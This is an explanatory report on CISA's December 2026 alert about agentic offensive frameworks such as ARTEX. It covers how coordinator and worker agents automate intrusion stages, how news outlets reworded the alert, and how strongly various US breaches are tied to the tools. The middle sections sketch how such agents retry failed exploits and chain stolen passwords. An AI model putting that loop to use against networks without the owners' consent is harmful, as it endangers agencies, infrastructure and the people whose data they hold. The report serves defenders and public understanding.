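# CISA's December 2026 warning of AI-agent attacks on US federal and state agencies

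## What agentic offensive frameworks are and what CISA does

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian computer networks. On 1 December 2026, it emailed subscribers a short alert titled *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. In the alert, CISA reports "numerous incidents" in which attackers used a new kind of software against federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure.

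An agentic offensive framework (AOF) is software that lets AI agents carry out stages of a network intrusion. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, controls the agents. Reports most often mention ARTEX, an open-source AOF that appeared in July 2026. Cairn is another AOF. An incident is an event that harms or imminently threatens an information system, so "numerous incidents" does not necessarily mean numerous successful breaches.

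### CISA's remit and leadership

CISA's firmest duties are to the Federal Civilian Executive Branch (FCEB) agencies. These include departments such as Agriculture, Treasury and Justice, but not the military, the intelligence agencies, the courts or Congress. CISA can give FCEB agencies orders, called binding operational directives. In the December alert, it refers readers to a directive on which security updates to install first.

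It has no such power over state, local, tribal and territorial (SLTT) governments, or over the mostly private companies that run critical infrastructure such as electricity, water, hospitals and banking. It offers them advice and help, which they can decline. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, for example, CISA provided "voluntary, no-cost services" such as vulnerability scanning and set up a hub for sharing threat information, according to a spokesperson quoted in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026). The FBI handles criminal investigations and publishes its own warnings.

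Nick Andersen has run CISA as acting director since February 2026. The agency has had no Senate-confirmed head since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Matishak and Smalley report that in that time it has lost more than 1,000 people (a third of its workforce) and billions of dollars in funding.

Federal law limited Andersen's time as acting director to 210 days, but press accounts differ on when that period ended. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, treated it as still running on 2 November. Matishak and Smalley write that the term expired on 24 September and that a "bureaucratic move" kept Andersen in place. According to both accounts, a nomination allows an acting director to serve longer. On 9 November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data analytics firm Palantir.

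LoSapio's confirmation as CISA director is in doubt. At a Senate hearing on 19 November, LoSapio called CISA one of the few government agencies with a defensive cyber role but offered little on how to rebuild it, according to *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026). LoSapio also denied that the US Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same day that a Democratic and a Republican senator planned to place holds, formal objections that make a quick vote hard to arrange. If the Senate adjourns in December without approving LoSapio, Trump will have to resubmit the nomination to a Democratic-controlled Senate.

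### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which systems the target has and which of them face the internet. The attacker then gains initial access, perhaps through a server that hasn't been updated or with a stolen password. This foothold usually carries few rights, so the attacker next seeks privileged access, meaning control of an account or system with administrator-level rights. In lateral movement, the attacker moves through the network from the first machine they entered to the ones they care about. In exfiltration, the attacker steals data by copying it out.

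Real intrusions are less orderly than this list. An attacker may return to reconnaissance several times as each new machine reveals others, or may get administrator rights with the first password. But the list is useful for identifying what a given tool automates.

### How the software works

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and chooses again. The law firm Reed Smith, summarizing guidance from US and allied cybersecurity agencies, describes systems in which several agents work together, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory.

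An AOF applies that arrangement to breaking into networks. A human operator states a target and a goal, and a coordinating agent splits the goal into tasks. Worker agents carry these out, mostly with the ordinary scanning and testing programs that human specialists already use. They add their findings to a shared record, which the coordinator consults before assigning the next tasks. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), a post from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, describes ARTEX in almost exactly this way. The operator has relatively little to do once a task has begun. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, writes that the platforms turn goals described in words into commands that agents execute.

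Cisco Talos found some frameworks that operators control from a messaging app, some with a web page for monitoring the agents, and some that plug into an AI assistant the operator already has.

The framework usually doesn't include a language model. The operator connects one, typically by renting access from an outside provider, and ARTEX, for example, can work with several models. An AOF can therefore improve without any change to its code when a better model comes out. If the operator rents access, the provider handles the requests and has a chance of noticing what they are for.

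Suppose a company hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could reach its customer records, and the tester enters that as the goal. The coordinator starts with one task, listing the company's systems that face the internet. A worker runs a mapping tool and finds forty. The coordinator divides these among several workers. Most find nothing, but one reports a weakness in an old portal for suppliers. A worker tries to exploit the weakness and fails. The model receives the error message and suggests a different approach, which works. On the portal, the worker finds a password for another system. The coordinator then creates a task that nobody could have written at the start, to find out what the password opens. The loop continues until an agent reaches the customer records, the coordinator runs out of promising tasks, or the tester stops it.

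A conventional vulnerability scanner would have stopped at the portal. Scanners check systems against a list of known flaws and report the matches, leaving a person to decide which findings matter and what to try. A scanner cannot respond to a failed attempt or connect a password found in one place with a system in another.

A chatbot could have helped with any single step, but a person would have had to describe the situation, copy out the suggestion, run it and paste the error back in each time. A person can only do this for a few targets at once.

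In a September 2026 report quoted by Gizmodo, Google's threat researchers wrote that attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions". Simple prompting and the use of an agentic framework can be hard to tell apart, though. CyberInsider, covering the same report, describes a second-quarter intrusion in which the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of ready-made agent instructions, which is more than asking for advice and probably less than a full framework. In another case, a financially motivated actor used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. Google selected this single case from its own investigations, so it shows that such speed is possible but not how common it is.

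It is less clear how many of the stages these tools can handle without a person. In an advisory of 13 November, quoted in *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), the FBI describes attackers using ARTEX to automate multiple phases "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration". In its post of the same day, Cisco Talos reports having seen "full automation of the attack chain", but a few paragraphs later it names autonomous movement through the network, followed by data theft, as something these frameworks will most likely develop. The two statements could be reconciled by reading "attack chain" as the early stages, up to and just after the break-in. CISA claims less than either the FBI or Talos, stating in its definition that AOFs "automate stages of offensive cyber activities" without specifying which stages.

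### Why testers build such tools, and why intruders can use them

Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Good testers are scarce and expensive, and a large organization has far more systems than they can examine by hand. Google notes in a post about its AI red team (staff who attack the company's own systems) that human constraints have historically limited the scale of cyberattacks. The same constraints limit testing, and software that does the routine work lets a small team test more systems more often.

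A security test is only informative if it resembles a real attack. A tool that merely guessed at weaknesses would leave the owner unsure which ones mattered, so testers want a tool that can break in. The same tool can break in without the owner's permission, and the framework has no reliable way to check whether the owner has agreed to the test. Stanton reports that ARTEX's developer described the tool as meant for "authorized security testing within defined scopes". According to Cisco Talos, public reporting documented its use in criminal and targeted intrusions within weeks of its release.

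Ransomware gangs have used Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for professional testers, since before AI agents existed. But Cobalt Strike needs an operator who knows what to do next, while an AOF supplies some of that knowledge. The FBI and Cisco Talos both conclude that such tools lower the skill an attacker needs, which seems right for the routine parts of an intrusion. Somebody still has to set up the framework, pick the targets and use what the agents bring back.

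### Where the term comes from

Among the main public reports, the earliest dated use of "agentic offensive frameworks" is in the title of a blog post of 30 October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), whose full title continues "Enter Agentic Offensive Frameworks". The group wrote it with Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The word "Enter" suggests they thought they were introducing something, but the post's summary uses "agentic pentesting frameworks" instead, so the label wasn't settled even within the post.

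Google had been using similar phrases for months. A Google report from June 2026 or earlier refers to "autonomous attack frameworks". Cybersecurity Dive's coverage of the September report described groups that had incorporated AI into their "attack frameworks". Neither is the exact phrase. Google probably coined it, or at least put it into circulation, though someone may have used such an obvious combination of words before.

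Other writers did not adopt Google's term at once. Two weeks after Google's post, Cisco Talos used "AI-enabled penetration testing frameworks". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) used "multi-agent offensive frameworks" on 17 November. CISA then adopted Google's term and its abbreviation, and listed Google's post among the alert's resources. The names cover much the same software, but "penetration testing" describes the purpose its developers give for it, while "offensive" describes what it can do, whoever runs it.

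### Why official texts say "super intelligence"

In CISA's full definition, AOFs use "super intelligence (SI) agents". The wording comes from The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It requires executive branch agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the rule covers correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. The White House said the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities.

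Only the vocabulary has changed. Under the order, Super Intelligence means the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in existing federal law. The law defines that term broadly, as any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This would include a lot of simple software. In the AI industry, by contrast, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. CISA's "SI agents" are therefore AI agents, and the agency is not claiming that they are smarter than the people they attack.

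A separate legal definition may follow. Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 60 days ended on 28 November, three days before CISA emailed its alert. Giella still gave the existing definition on 6 December.

The FBI follows the same rule. When it warned on 5 December of "SI-enabled campaigns", Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau was using the term because of the order. Elsewhere usage is mixed, so anyone searching the official record for these attacks has to try both terms. Giella found both on a single State Department web page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so their security teams will receive federal warnings about SI and write their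 own reports about AI. An earlier CISA bulletin uses "agentic AI", and even the December alert lists a Canadian advisory under its original title, which includes "ai-enabled tools".

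## What CISA's alert says and what it leaves out

Most of CISA's alert is advice to defenders. Only two sentences, at the top, report what the agency has seen. In the first, CISA says it has observed attackers using AOFs to increase the speed and scale of their intrusions. The second is the one about "numerous incidents". News outlets based most of their coverage on these two sentences, and a few outlets changed the meaning.

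### The release date

News accounts differ on the alert's release date. The alert's web address contains the date 30 November 2026, a Monday, but CISA emailed subscribers at 9:42 on Tuesday morning. Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, and Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, give Monday. Greig gives Tuesday, as does Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*.

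Monday is the correct date for the alert. *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026), a summary on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, appeared at 5:02 p.m. Eastern time that day, so the alert was already public by then.

According to the Tuesday email, the information has "recently been updated", so CISA may have changed the text overnight, though the phrase may just come from the mailing template. Any change was probably small, because the aggregator's Monday summary already includes the kinds of incident to rehearse for, the contribution of Canada's cyber agency, and CISA's claim that attackers' methods are the same as before.

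### Targets, tools and period

CISA places the incidents in three groups of US organizations: FCEB agencies, SLTT governments (state, local, tribal and territorial ones), and operators of critical infrastructure. It doesn't say how many occurred in each group. Its wording implies at least one in each, but nearly all of them could have been in a single group. The alert also doesn't establish that attackers hit a tribal or territorial government, because SLTT is a standard label that CISA could use even if the only incidents in that group were at a few county offices.

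Greig lists recent breaches alongside the alert, but the FCEB label does not cover some of the victims, such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the federal courts.

CISA can see much more of the first group than of the other two. According to the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) from OMB, the White House budget office, a monitoring program gives CISA a "near real-time view" of threats across federal agencies. By the end of that fiscal year, 36 agencies had also joined an arrangement that lets CISA hunt continuously for intruders. Outside the federal government, CISA depends far more on reports from victims and security companies. Its total might not include a city that hired a private firm and didn't report the attack, so it probably undercounts the second and third groups.

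The alert names five tools as examples: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. It names them only in its first sentence, which covers what attackers in general have used. In the second sentence, about incidents in the United States, CISA writes only "AOFs". Read strictly, the alert doesn't establish that all five tools were involved in US incidents, or which tool attackers used against which group. Greig combines the two sentences and reports that CISA responded to cyberattacks involving all five.

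Otto adds that many incidents have centered on ARTEX. This claim isn't in the alert either, though the alert gives some reason to believe it. CISA puts ARTEX first in a list that isn't alphabetical, and three of the six documents it recommends have ARTEX in their titles.

The alert counts incidents "as of November 2026" but gives no start date, so nobody can work out a rate or tell whether incidents were becoming more frequent. ARTEX appeared in July, so incidents involving it must fall within about five months, but the alert gives no such limit for the other tools. It is also unclear whether CISA counted all of November.

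CISA writes that it "observed and responded to" the incidents, and "responded" could cover several kinds of work. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) lists the agency's response activities, which include giving affected organizations technical help, identifying others at risk, and helping organizations share information. The alert doesn't cite this list, but CISA's staff may have worked inside some victims' networks and only passed on a warning in other cases.

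### What counts as an incident

The same part of the U.S. Code, which governs CISA, defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. The danger to information can be to its integrity (someone might alter it), confidentiality (someone might read it) or availability (its owners might lose access).

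Because of the word "imminently", an attack can be an incident without being a breach. Suppose an attacker's agents start to exploit a weakness in a state's tax portal, and an administrator disconnects the portal before they get in. The attacker has taken nothing and controls nothing, so this is not a breach, but it is still an incident because the portal was in imminent danger.

CISA used the word "incident", which includes near misses. Congress created a narrower term, "cyber incident", for the rules on reporting by critical infrastructure companies. In the U.S. Code, that term excludes an occurrence that "imminently, but not actually, jeopardizes" a system or its information. The exclusion would be pointless if "incident" didn't already include such occurrences.

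A second, even broader definition applies to the information security of federal agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an incident can also be a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, repeats this wording in the *Definitions* section of its purchasing rules. Under this definition, an employee who ran ARTEX on an agency's network without permission would cause an incident. CISA probably isn't counting such cases, since it writes about "cyber threat actors" and malicious use.

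CISA doesn't say which definition of "incident" it is using, and it may mean the word as most people do. But its everyday use of the term is broad too. In January 2026, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, told Congress that CISA had "triaged over 30,000 incidents" in the previous year, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). He said CISA had supported just over 4,000 victims. One victim can have several incidents, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many incidents need little more than sorting. If CISA handles 30,000 incidents a year, "numerous" could mean a few dozen or several thousand.

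Federal agencies' own reports to CISA are on a similar scale, with 32,211 incidents in fiscal year 2023, up from 29,319 the year before, according to GovExec's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). Phishing emails accounted for 6,198 of them. GovExec calls the total "cyberattacks" in its headline, although the legal definition of an incident also includes rule violations. In its report on the same year, OMB sorts incidents by priority and covers "major incidents" separately. CISA does neither in its alert, so readers can't tell from it how serious the AOF incidents were.

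The incidents in CISA's total most likely include both successful breaches and attempts that defenders stopped, in proportions that CISA hasn't disclosed. CISA writes in its first sentence that attackers used AOFs to speed up "intrusions", which means that somebody got in, and it later describes signs of "AOF-enabled compromise". CISA would be unlikely to use these terms if it had seen only failed attempts.

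### The same techniques, faster

CISA's central claim is that AOFs let attackers "operate at a greater speed and scale" without changing their tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) or "the vulnerabilities they target". A tactic is what an attacker wants at a given stage, such as initial access. A technique is a general way to get it, such as exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing server. A procedure is how a particular attacker carries out the technique. CISA says that, as a result of the greater speed and scale, attackers target more organizations and pursue a greater variety of attack paths.

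Familiar techniques can produce more varied paths because a path is a sequence of steps, and attackers can combine old steps in many ways. Suppose an agency has ten systems that face the internet, and three well-known techniques might work on each. That makes thirty possible ways in, none of them new. A human intruder with one free afternoon would try the most promising three or four and move on to another target. Agents working in parallel could try all thirty, then repeat the process from any system they entered.

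Few attackers used to have time to look for obscure weaknesses on forgotten servers, which kept those servers fairly safe. If CISA is right, that protection is disappearing, even though the weaknesses and techniques are old.

Because the methods are old, CISA can tell organizations to follow its longstanding advice sooner and more thoroughly, rather than to adopt the new defenses that new methods might require.

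The security executives Zurier quotes mostly agree with CISA. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security, for instance, argues that AI has changed the economics, speed and scale of attacks but has not fundamentally changed how attackers break in. Their agreement is weak support because they offer no data of their own in the article, and several of them run companies that sell defenses.

CISA also offers no data. It compares AOF intrusions with "traditional offensive cyber campaigns" but doesn't say how long either typically takes, or how many organizations one attacker can now reach. Greig reports that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which contributed to the alert, has published a figure for the speed of some intrusions it dealt with. CISA links to the Canadian advisory but doesn't repeat the figure.

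CISA's claim about vulnerabilities may also be too absolute. Greig mentions an Amazon report that Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers use before its maker has a fix. If so, the tool did change which vulnerabilities those attackers could target. Exploiting an unknown flaw is an old technique, so CISA could still be right about TTPs. Its claim is better read as a description of the typical case than as a rule.

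CISA also doesn't explain how it determined that an incident involved an AOF. If intruders use the same techniques with or without an AOF, investigators can't identify its use from the techniques alone, so CISA must have had some other basis. Its investigators may have found the software itself, or inferred its use from the pace of the activity, which would be much weaker evidence. The word "involving" is also vague, since an attacker might have used an AOF throughout or only for reconnaissance.

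### What the alert does and doesn't reveal about attack types

The alert doesn't describe a single attack. The closest it comes is in the advice on planning, where CISA recommends rehearsing for "AOF-enabled incidents" and gives four examples:

- exploitation of public-facing systems, in which the attacker uses a flaw in something reachable from the internet, such as a web server
- identity compromise, in which the attacker takes over the account of a person or a program
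- API authorization abuse, in which the attacker gets data or actions that should be off limits through an API, an interface that programs use to make requests of one another
- exposure of secrets or credentials, meaning that passwords, access keys or similar items are somewhere an attacker can find them

CISA also advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of high-volume activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system it comes from. It explains that AOFs "may connect to external services" while they exploit a weakness or copy data out.

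CISA probably considers all four situations realistic for an attacker with an AOF. It also likely drew on incidents it had handled, since it had just responded to numerous cases and would have had little reason to invent examples.

But these are situations to rehearse for, and the list doesn't show whether each one occurred, how often, or in which of the three groups. The order may mean nothing. CISA introduces the examples with "including", so the absence of ransomware, for instance, isn't evidence that attackers with AOFs don't use it. The four situations also overlap, since an attacker who finds an exposed password and logs in with it has produced two of them.

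The examples could have appeared in a general incident-planning guide written before AOFs existed. This is consistent with CISA's claim that the techniques have not changed, but it means readers learn little from the list about AOFs in particular.

The warning signs have a similar weakness. Defenders can use them to detect that something is wrong, but not to establish that an AOF is responsible. CISA says only that the bursts and disabled tools are "consistent with" a compromise involving an AOF. Conventional scanning programs also produce bursts of activity, and ransomware gangs were disabling security tools long before they had AI agents.

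### What is missing

CISA doesn't say how many incidents, victims or successful breaches there were. It names no victims and dates no incidents. It doesn't identify the attackers, even by broad type, so they could be criminals, foreign governments or both. It doesn't disclose outcomes, such as whether anyone stole data, shut down a service or demanded money. It also doesn't say whether the incidents were separate or part of a few large campaigns, or which language models the attackers had connected to their frameworks.

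The alert doesn't give the number of federal agencies affected, and a spokesperson declined to elaborate when asked about it, according to Greig. The number could be large or small. CISA may have wanted to protect victims' confidentiality or ongoing investigations, but it hasn't given a reason.

The alert's most important omission for defenders is indicators of compromise, the traces, such as network addresses or file names, that suggest an intrusion. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, quoted by Zurier, welcomed the alert but thought it came late. If the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, Thomas said, "I want the fourth to hear about it while there's still time to act." He wanted warnings to cover what to look for, what to do first and whom to call. CISA describes general patterns to look for and recommends many actions, but the alert doesn't include the details a fourth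 company would need to recognize the attacker who hit the first three.

CISA refers readers to other sources for detail, including warnings from the FBI and the Canadian and British cyber agencies, and posts by Google and Microsoft. The title of the British warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, sums up CISA's central claim, so CISA wasn't alone in making it. CISA's main contribution was to confirm officially that attackers had used these tools against federal agencies, other US governments and critical infrastructure.

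### How news outlets reworded it

Journalists put "numerous incidents involving AOFs" into plainer English using words of different strength. "Attack" is only slightly stronger than "incident", because an attack can fail. "Intrusion" means the attacker got in, and "breach" usually implies that they also reached something they shouldn't have.

gHale (2026), in *How to Slow Down Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, kept "incidents" and followed CISA's sentence closely. Geller quoted it directly.

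Greig's headline was "CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies". Only "numerous" is in inner quotation marks because "attacks" isn't CISA's word, though it's a fair one for incidents caused by outsiders. "Responding" is more misleading, since it suggests that CISA was still dealing with the incidents. CISA wrote that it "has" responded, which leaves open whether any of the work continues. Later, in the sentence about the spokesperson who declined to give a number, Greig refers to agencies affected by "AOF breaches". A reader could easily conclude that the spokesperson had accepted the word "breaches", but nothing Greig quotes supports that.

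The biggest change came two days later, in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). The line below the headline states that CISA "reported intrusions across government and critical infrastructure", which combines two sentences from the alert. CISA used "intrusions" when describing what attackers do with AOFs in general, but "incidents" when discussing government and critical infrastructure. Eddy's version may well be true, since at least some of the incidents were probably intrusions, but CISA didn't say that.

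Some articles also described the alert alongside breaches that CISA hadn't mentioned. Otto quotes the alert and, in the next sentence, writes of a link between AOFs and recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury Department and the College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT. Someone reading quickly could mistake these for examples of CISA's "numerous incidents".

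## Which US government breaches have been tied to these tools

CISA named no victims in its alert, but unnamed officials have told reporters that hackers likely used ARTEX in three breaches, which affected an intelligence system that the CIA shares with other agencies, an FBI crime database, and networks at the Department of Agriculture. No US agency appears to have said on the record that attackers used an AOF against it. The victim that has come closest to saying so is the College Board, a nonprofit.

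Reporters have mentioned many other breaches alongside the alert. Greig, for example, also lists breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation and Justice, and at the US Courts. For most of these, the only public connection with AOFs is that the breaches became known in the same few months.

### Sorting the breaches by evidence

The table ranks the breaches by who has linked them to an AOF. An on-the-record statement from the victim or an investigating agency would be the best evidence. Reports from unnamed sources are weaker, because readers can't judge how much those people know. "Timing only" means the breach became public around the time of the warnings about AOFs. A dash marks a detail that is unclear from the coverage.

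| Victim | Public since | Systems and data affected | Suspects | Evidence of an AOF | In the FCEB group? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College Board (a nonprofit) | 27 November | Systems for new accounts and financial aid applications; basic account details, power to reset some passwords | — | On the record, but preliminary | No |
| CIA, Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and at least one other spy agency | 24 November | Shared system for analyzing open-source intelligence; some unclassified information | China-affiliated hackers | Unnamed sources, two newsrooms | No |
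| FBI | By 23 November | National Crime Information Center; losses unclear | China-linked hackers | Unnamed sources, one newsroom | Probably, as part of Justice |
| Agriculture | November, before the 24th | Department networks; losses unclear | China-linked hackers | Unnamed sources, one newsroom | Yes |
| Treasury (FinCEN) | 24 November | A "limited subset" of systems; losses undisclosed | — | Timing, plus one statement that gives no source | Yes |
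| Defense (personnel data) | 28 September | Personnel system; records of about 3.1 million people, living and dead | — | Timing only | No |
| Defense (freezers) | October | Freezers on military bases | Iran | Timing only | No |
| Homeland Security | October | Staff contact details and sensitive job information | A hacktivist group, which claimed responsibility | Timing only | Yes |
| Transportation | 14 October | — | — | Timing only | Yes |
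| Justice (ATF) | By 25 November | — | Apparently the Qilin ransomware gang | Timing only | Yes |
| US Courts | October | Outage at the federal bankruptcy courts | — | Timing only | No |

A breach's timing is poor evidence that these tools were involved, because federal agencies have many incidents and did well before ARTEX existed. A reporter could find several serious ones in any autumn to mention alongside a new warning.

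### The intelligence system

*The New York Times* first reported the CIA breach on 24 November. According to The Straits Times' reprint of that report, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), the CIA and at least two other spy agencies had recently discovered a breach that exposed some of their unclassified information. One of the others is ODNI, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Another may be the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and is named in Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026), an entry in an online catalog of AI incidents.

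The attackers got into a system that analysts use to draw intelligence from public and commercial data. In Starks (2026), *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress explained why a foreign government would want this access. The news articles, satellite images and paid data feeds in such a system aren't secret, but an intruder may be able to see what analysts search for and which topics they follow. That would reveal what US intelligence cares about and what it is missing. Bernstein said such systems are also hard to protect because they have to stay connected to the public internet.

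Officials confirmed the disruption but played down its effects. Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) says a CIA official told the *Washington Examiner* that the problem was over and had not reached any classified systems. An ODNI official also said that classified systems were not disrupted. Neither statement mentions AI, and the CIA declined to comment to CNN and CyberScoop. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also relied on unnamed people, including one who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption was over.

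The connection with ARTEX comes from two newsrooms, the *Times* and DiMolfetta's outlet, Nextgov, and both were cautious at first. According to the AI-generated summary above the reprint, the attackers may have used ARTEX, and investigators suspected China but had not confirmed it. Bureau of AI says Nextgov reported a belief that ARTEX was involved. Reports from two newsrooms are stronger evidence than a report from one, though both may have spoken to the same people.

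By 4 December, officials were surer about who had done it, telling the *Times* they were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They still said only that the hackers had "likely" used the tool. Investigators can have good reasons to blame a particular group, such as its choice of target or the servers it used, without knowing whether an AI agent or a person ran the intrusion.

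A few outlets then dropped the qualification from their headlines, as in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). The article also quotes a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, who said that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools. This makes it more plausible that they used ARTEX somewhere, but it isn't evidence that they used it against the CIA.

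### The FBI database and the Agriculture Department

The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is an FBI database that police across the United States use to look up criminal records and fugitives. The NCIC breach was public by 23 November, and the FBI has said it is investigating. Its director, Kash Patel, declined to discuss the breach, citing the investigation, according to Starks in CyberScoop. Starks reports two recent intrusions at the FBI, but the reports about ARTEX concern only the one at NCIC.

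Inquisitr reports that officials told the *Times* the hackers had likely used ARTEX on NCIC. The account doesn't establish what they took. Access to the police database might let someone learn whether the police are looking for a given person or, if they could change records, remove a warrant. There is no public evidence so far that the hackers did either.

The FBI has not confirmed the connection with ARTEX in its public warnings. On 5 December, the day after the *Times* report, it announced that attackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against organizations worldwide, including "government and law enforcement". According to Skinner, the FBI didn't specify which US agencies the attackers had targeted. The NCIC breach would fit the FBI's description, but so would an attack on a foreign police force.

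The Agriculture Department's case is the least certain of the three. Skinner notes that the department reported a cybersecurity incident affecting its systems, so the breach itself is not in doubt. IT staff took several systems offline in November, according to the headline of a Nextgov story that Greig cites. The *Times* report of 4 December also covered the department's networks, according to Faisal's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Breach CIA and FBI Systems, NYT Reports* (2026). Faisal adds that the extent of the intrusions and what the hackers took remain unclear. Some of the intrusions were still unconfirmed, according to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026).

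Inquisitr, Constantin, Faisal and YAC News all retell the same *Times* report, so they count as one source. The link for the FBI and Agriculture therefore rests on one newsroom's conversations with officials and outside experts. The *Times* has good sources on intelligence matters, and its report deserves some weight. But the retellings don't explain how the officials recognized ARTEX, so it is hard to tell whether the link is a forensic finding or an educated guess.

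### Treasury

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks, casinos and other businesses. On the evening of 24 November, it posted a notice on its filing website about an incident that had "resulted in unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems". It took some systems offline but kept the filing website running, and it extended deadlines to 30 December (Constantin, 2026, *FinCEN hack*).

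FinCEN did not disclose which systems the intruder had reached, how, for how long, or whether any data was missing, according to Otto (2026), *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. A spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a breach of the database of bank reports or the database of companies' true owners, according to Greig (2026), *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*. Those are probably the two most valuable things FinCEN holds, so the damage may be modest if the finding stands.

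The spokesperson also said that CISA and the FBI were helping with the investigation. FinCEN is part of an FCEB department, so the incident matches CISA's sentence in the type of agency, as well as in the month and CISA's response. It would match fully if the attackers had used an AOF, but Greig's article connects ARTEX only with the CIA breach, and Otto's doesn't mention it.

No group had claimed the attack when Greig wrote about it. Greig notes that US authorities blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for earlier Treasury breaches in 2024 and 2025. Those breaches don't establish who carried out the latest attack or what software they used, though it would be unsurprising if the same country were responsible again.

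News of the FinCEN incident and news of the CIA breach came out within hours of each other on the same day, which encouraged people to connect them. The spy agencies had discovered their breach earlier, and FinCEN hadn't given a date for its own, so the headline of Ancell (2026), *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach*, misleadingly suggests that the attacks themselves were hours apart. Ancell reports that officials didn't describe the incidents as part of a wider attack.

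### Testing CyberScoop's statement

Otto wrote in CyberScoop's 1 December article about CISA's alert that the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board "have all been linked to use of these frameworks". Otto doesn't say who made that connection, but each name is hyperlinked to an earlier CyberScoop story.

The CIA story, published by Starks on 24 November, doesn't mention ARTEX or any other AI tool. The statement is still defensible because the *Times* and Nextgov had reported such a link by then, but Otto's reader would have to know that already.

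The Treasury story is Otto's own report of 25 November on FinCEN. It doesn't mention AI, and Otto wrote that it was unclear whether the FinCEN and CIA incidents were related. Otto may have learned more by 1 December, but the article published that day gives no source for a change of view. Faisal's summary of the *Times* report of 4 December doesn't list the Treasury among the compromised systems either. Until someone provides a source, the Treasury breach belongs with those linked to the warnings only by timing.

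The College Board story supports the statement. Besides the SAT, the College Board runs the CSS Profile, an application for student financial aid. It disclosed a breach on Friday, 27 November. Its "preliminary assessment" was that the activity involved "sophisticated AI tools" that attackers had recently used against other major institutions (Greig, 2026, *College Board says ‘sophisticated AI tools’ used to breach user accounts*). A spokesperson told the *Times* that the incident showed the "markings" of an attack carried out with the help of "ARTEX or similar" AI software (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *High Schoolers Rejoice as the Company Responsible for SAT Tests Is Attacked*).

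"Markings" suggests that investigators inferred the tool from how the attackers behaved, rather than finding a copy of it. "Or similar" suggests they couldn't tell ARTEX from its competitors. Otto (2026) points out in *College Board limits services as it investigates security incident* that the FBI hasn't publicly confirmed a link. An organization that has just lost customer data also has some reason to emphasize how advanced its attackers were. Even so, the victim here has publicly described what happened on its own systems, which hasn't happened in any of the government cases.

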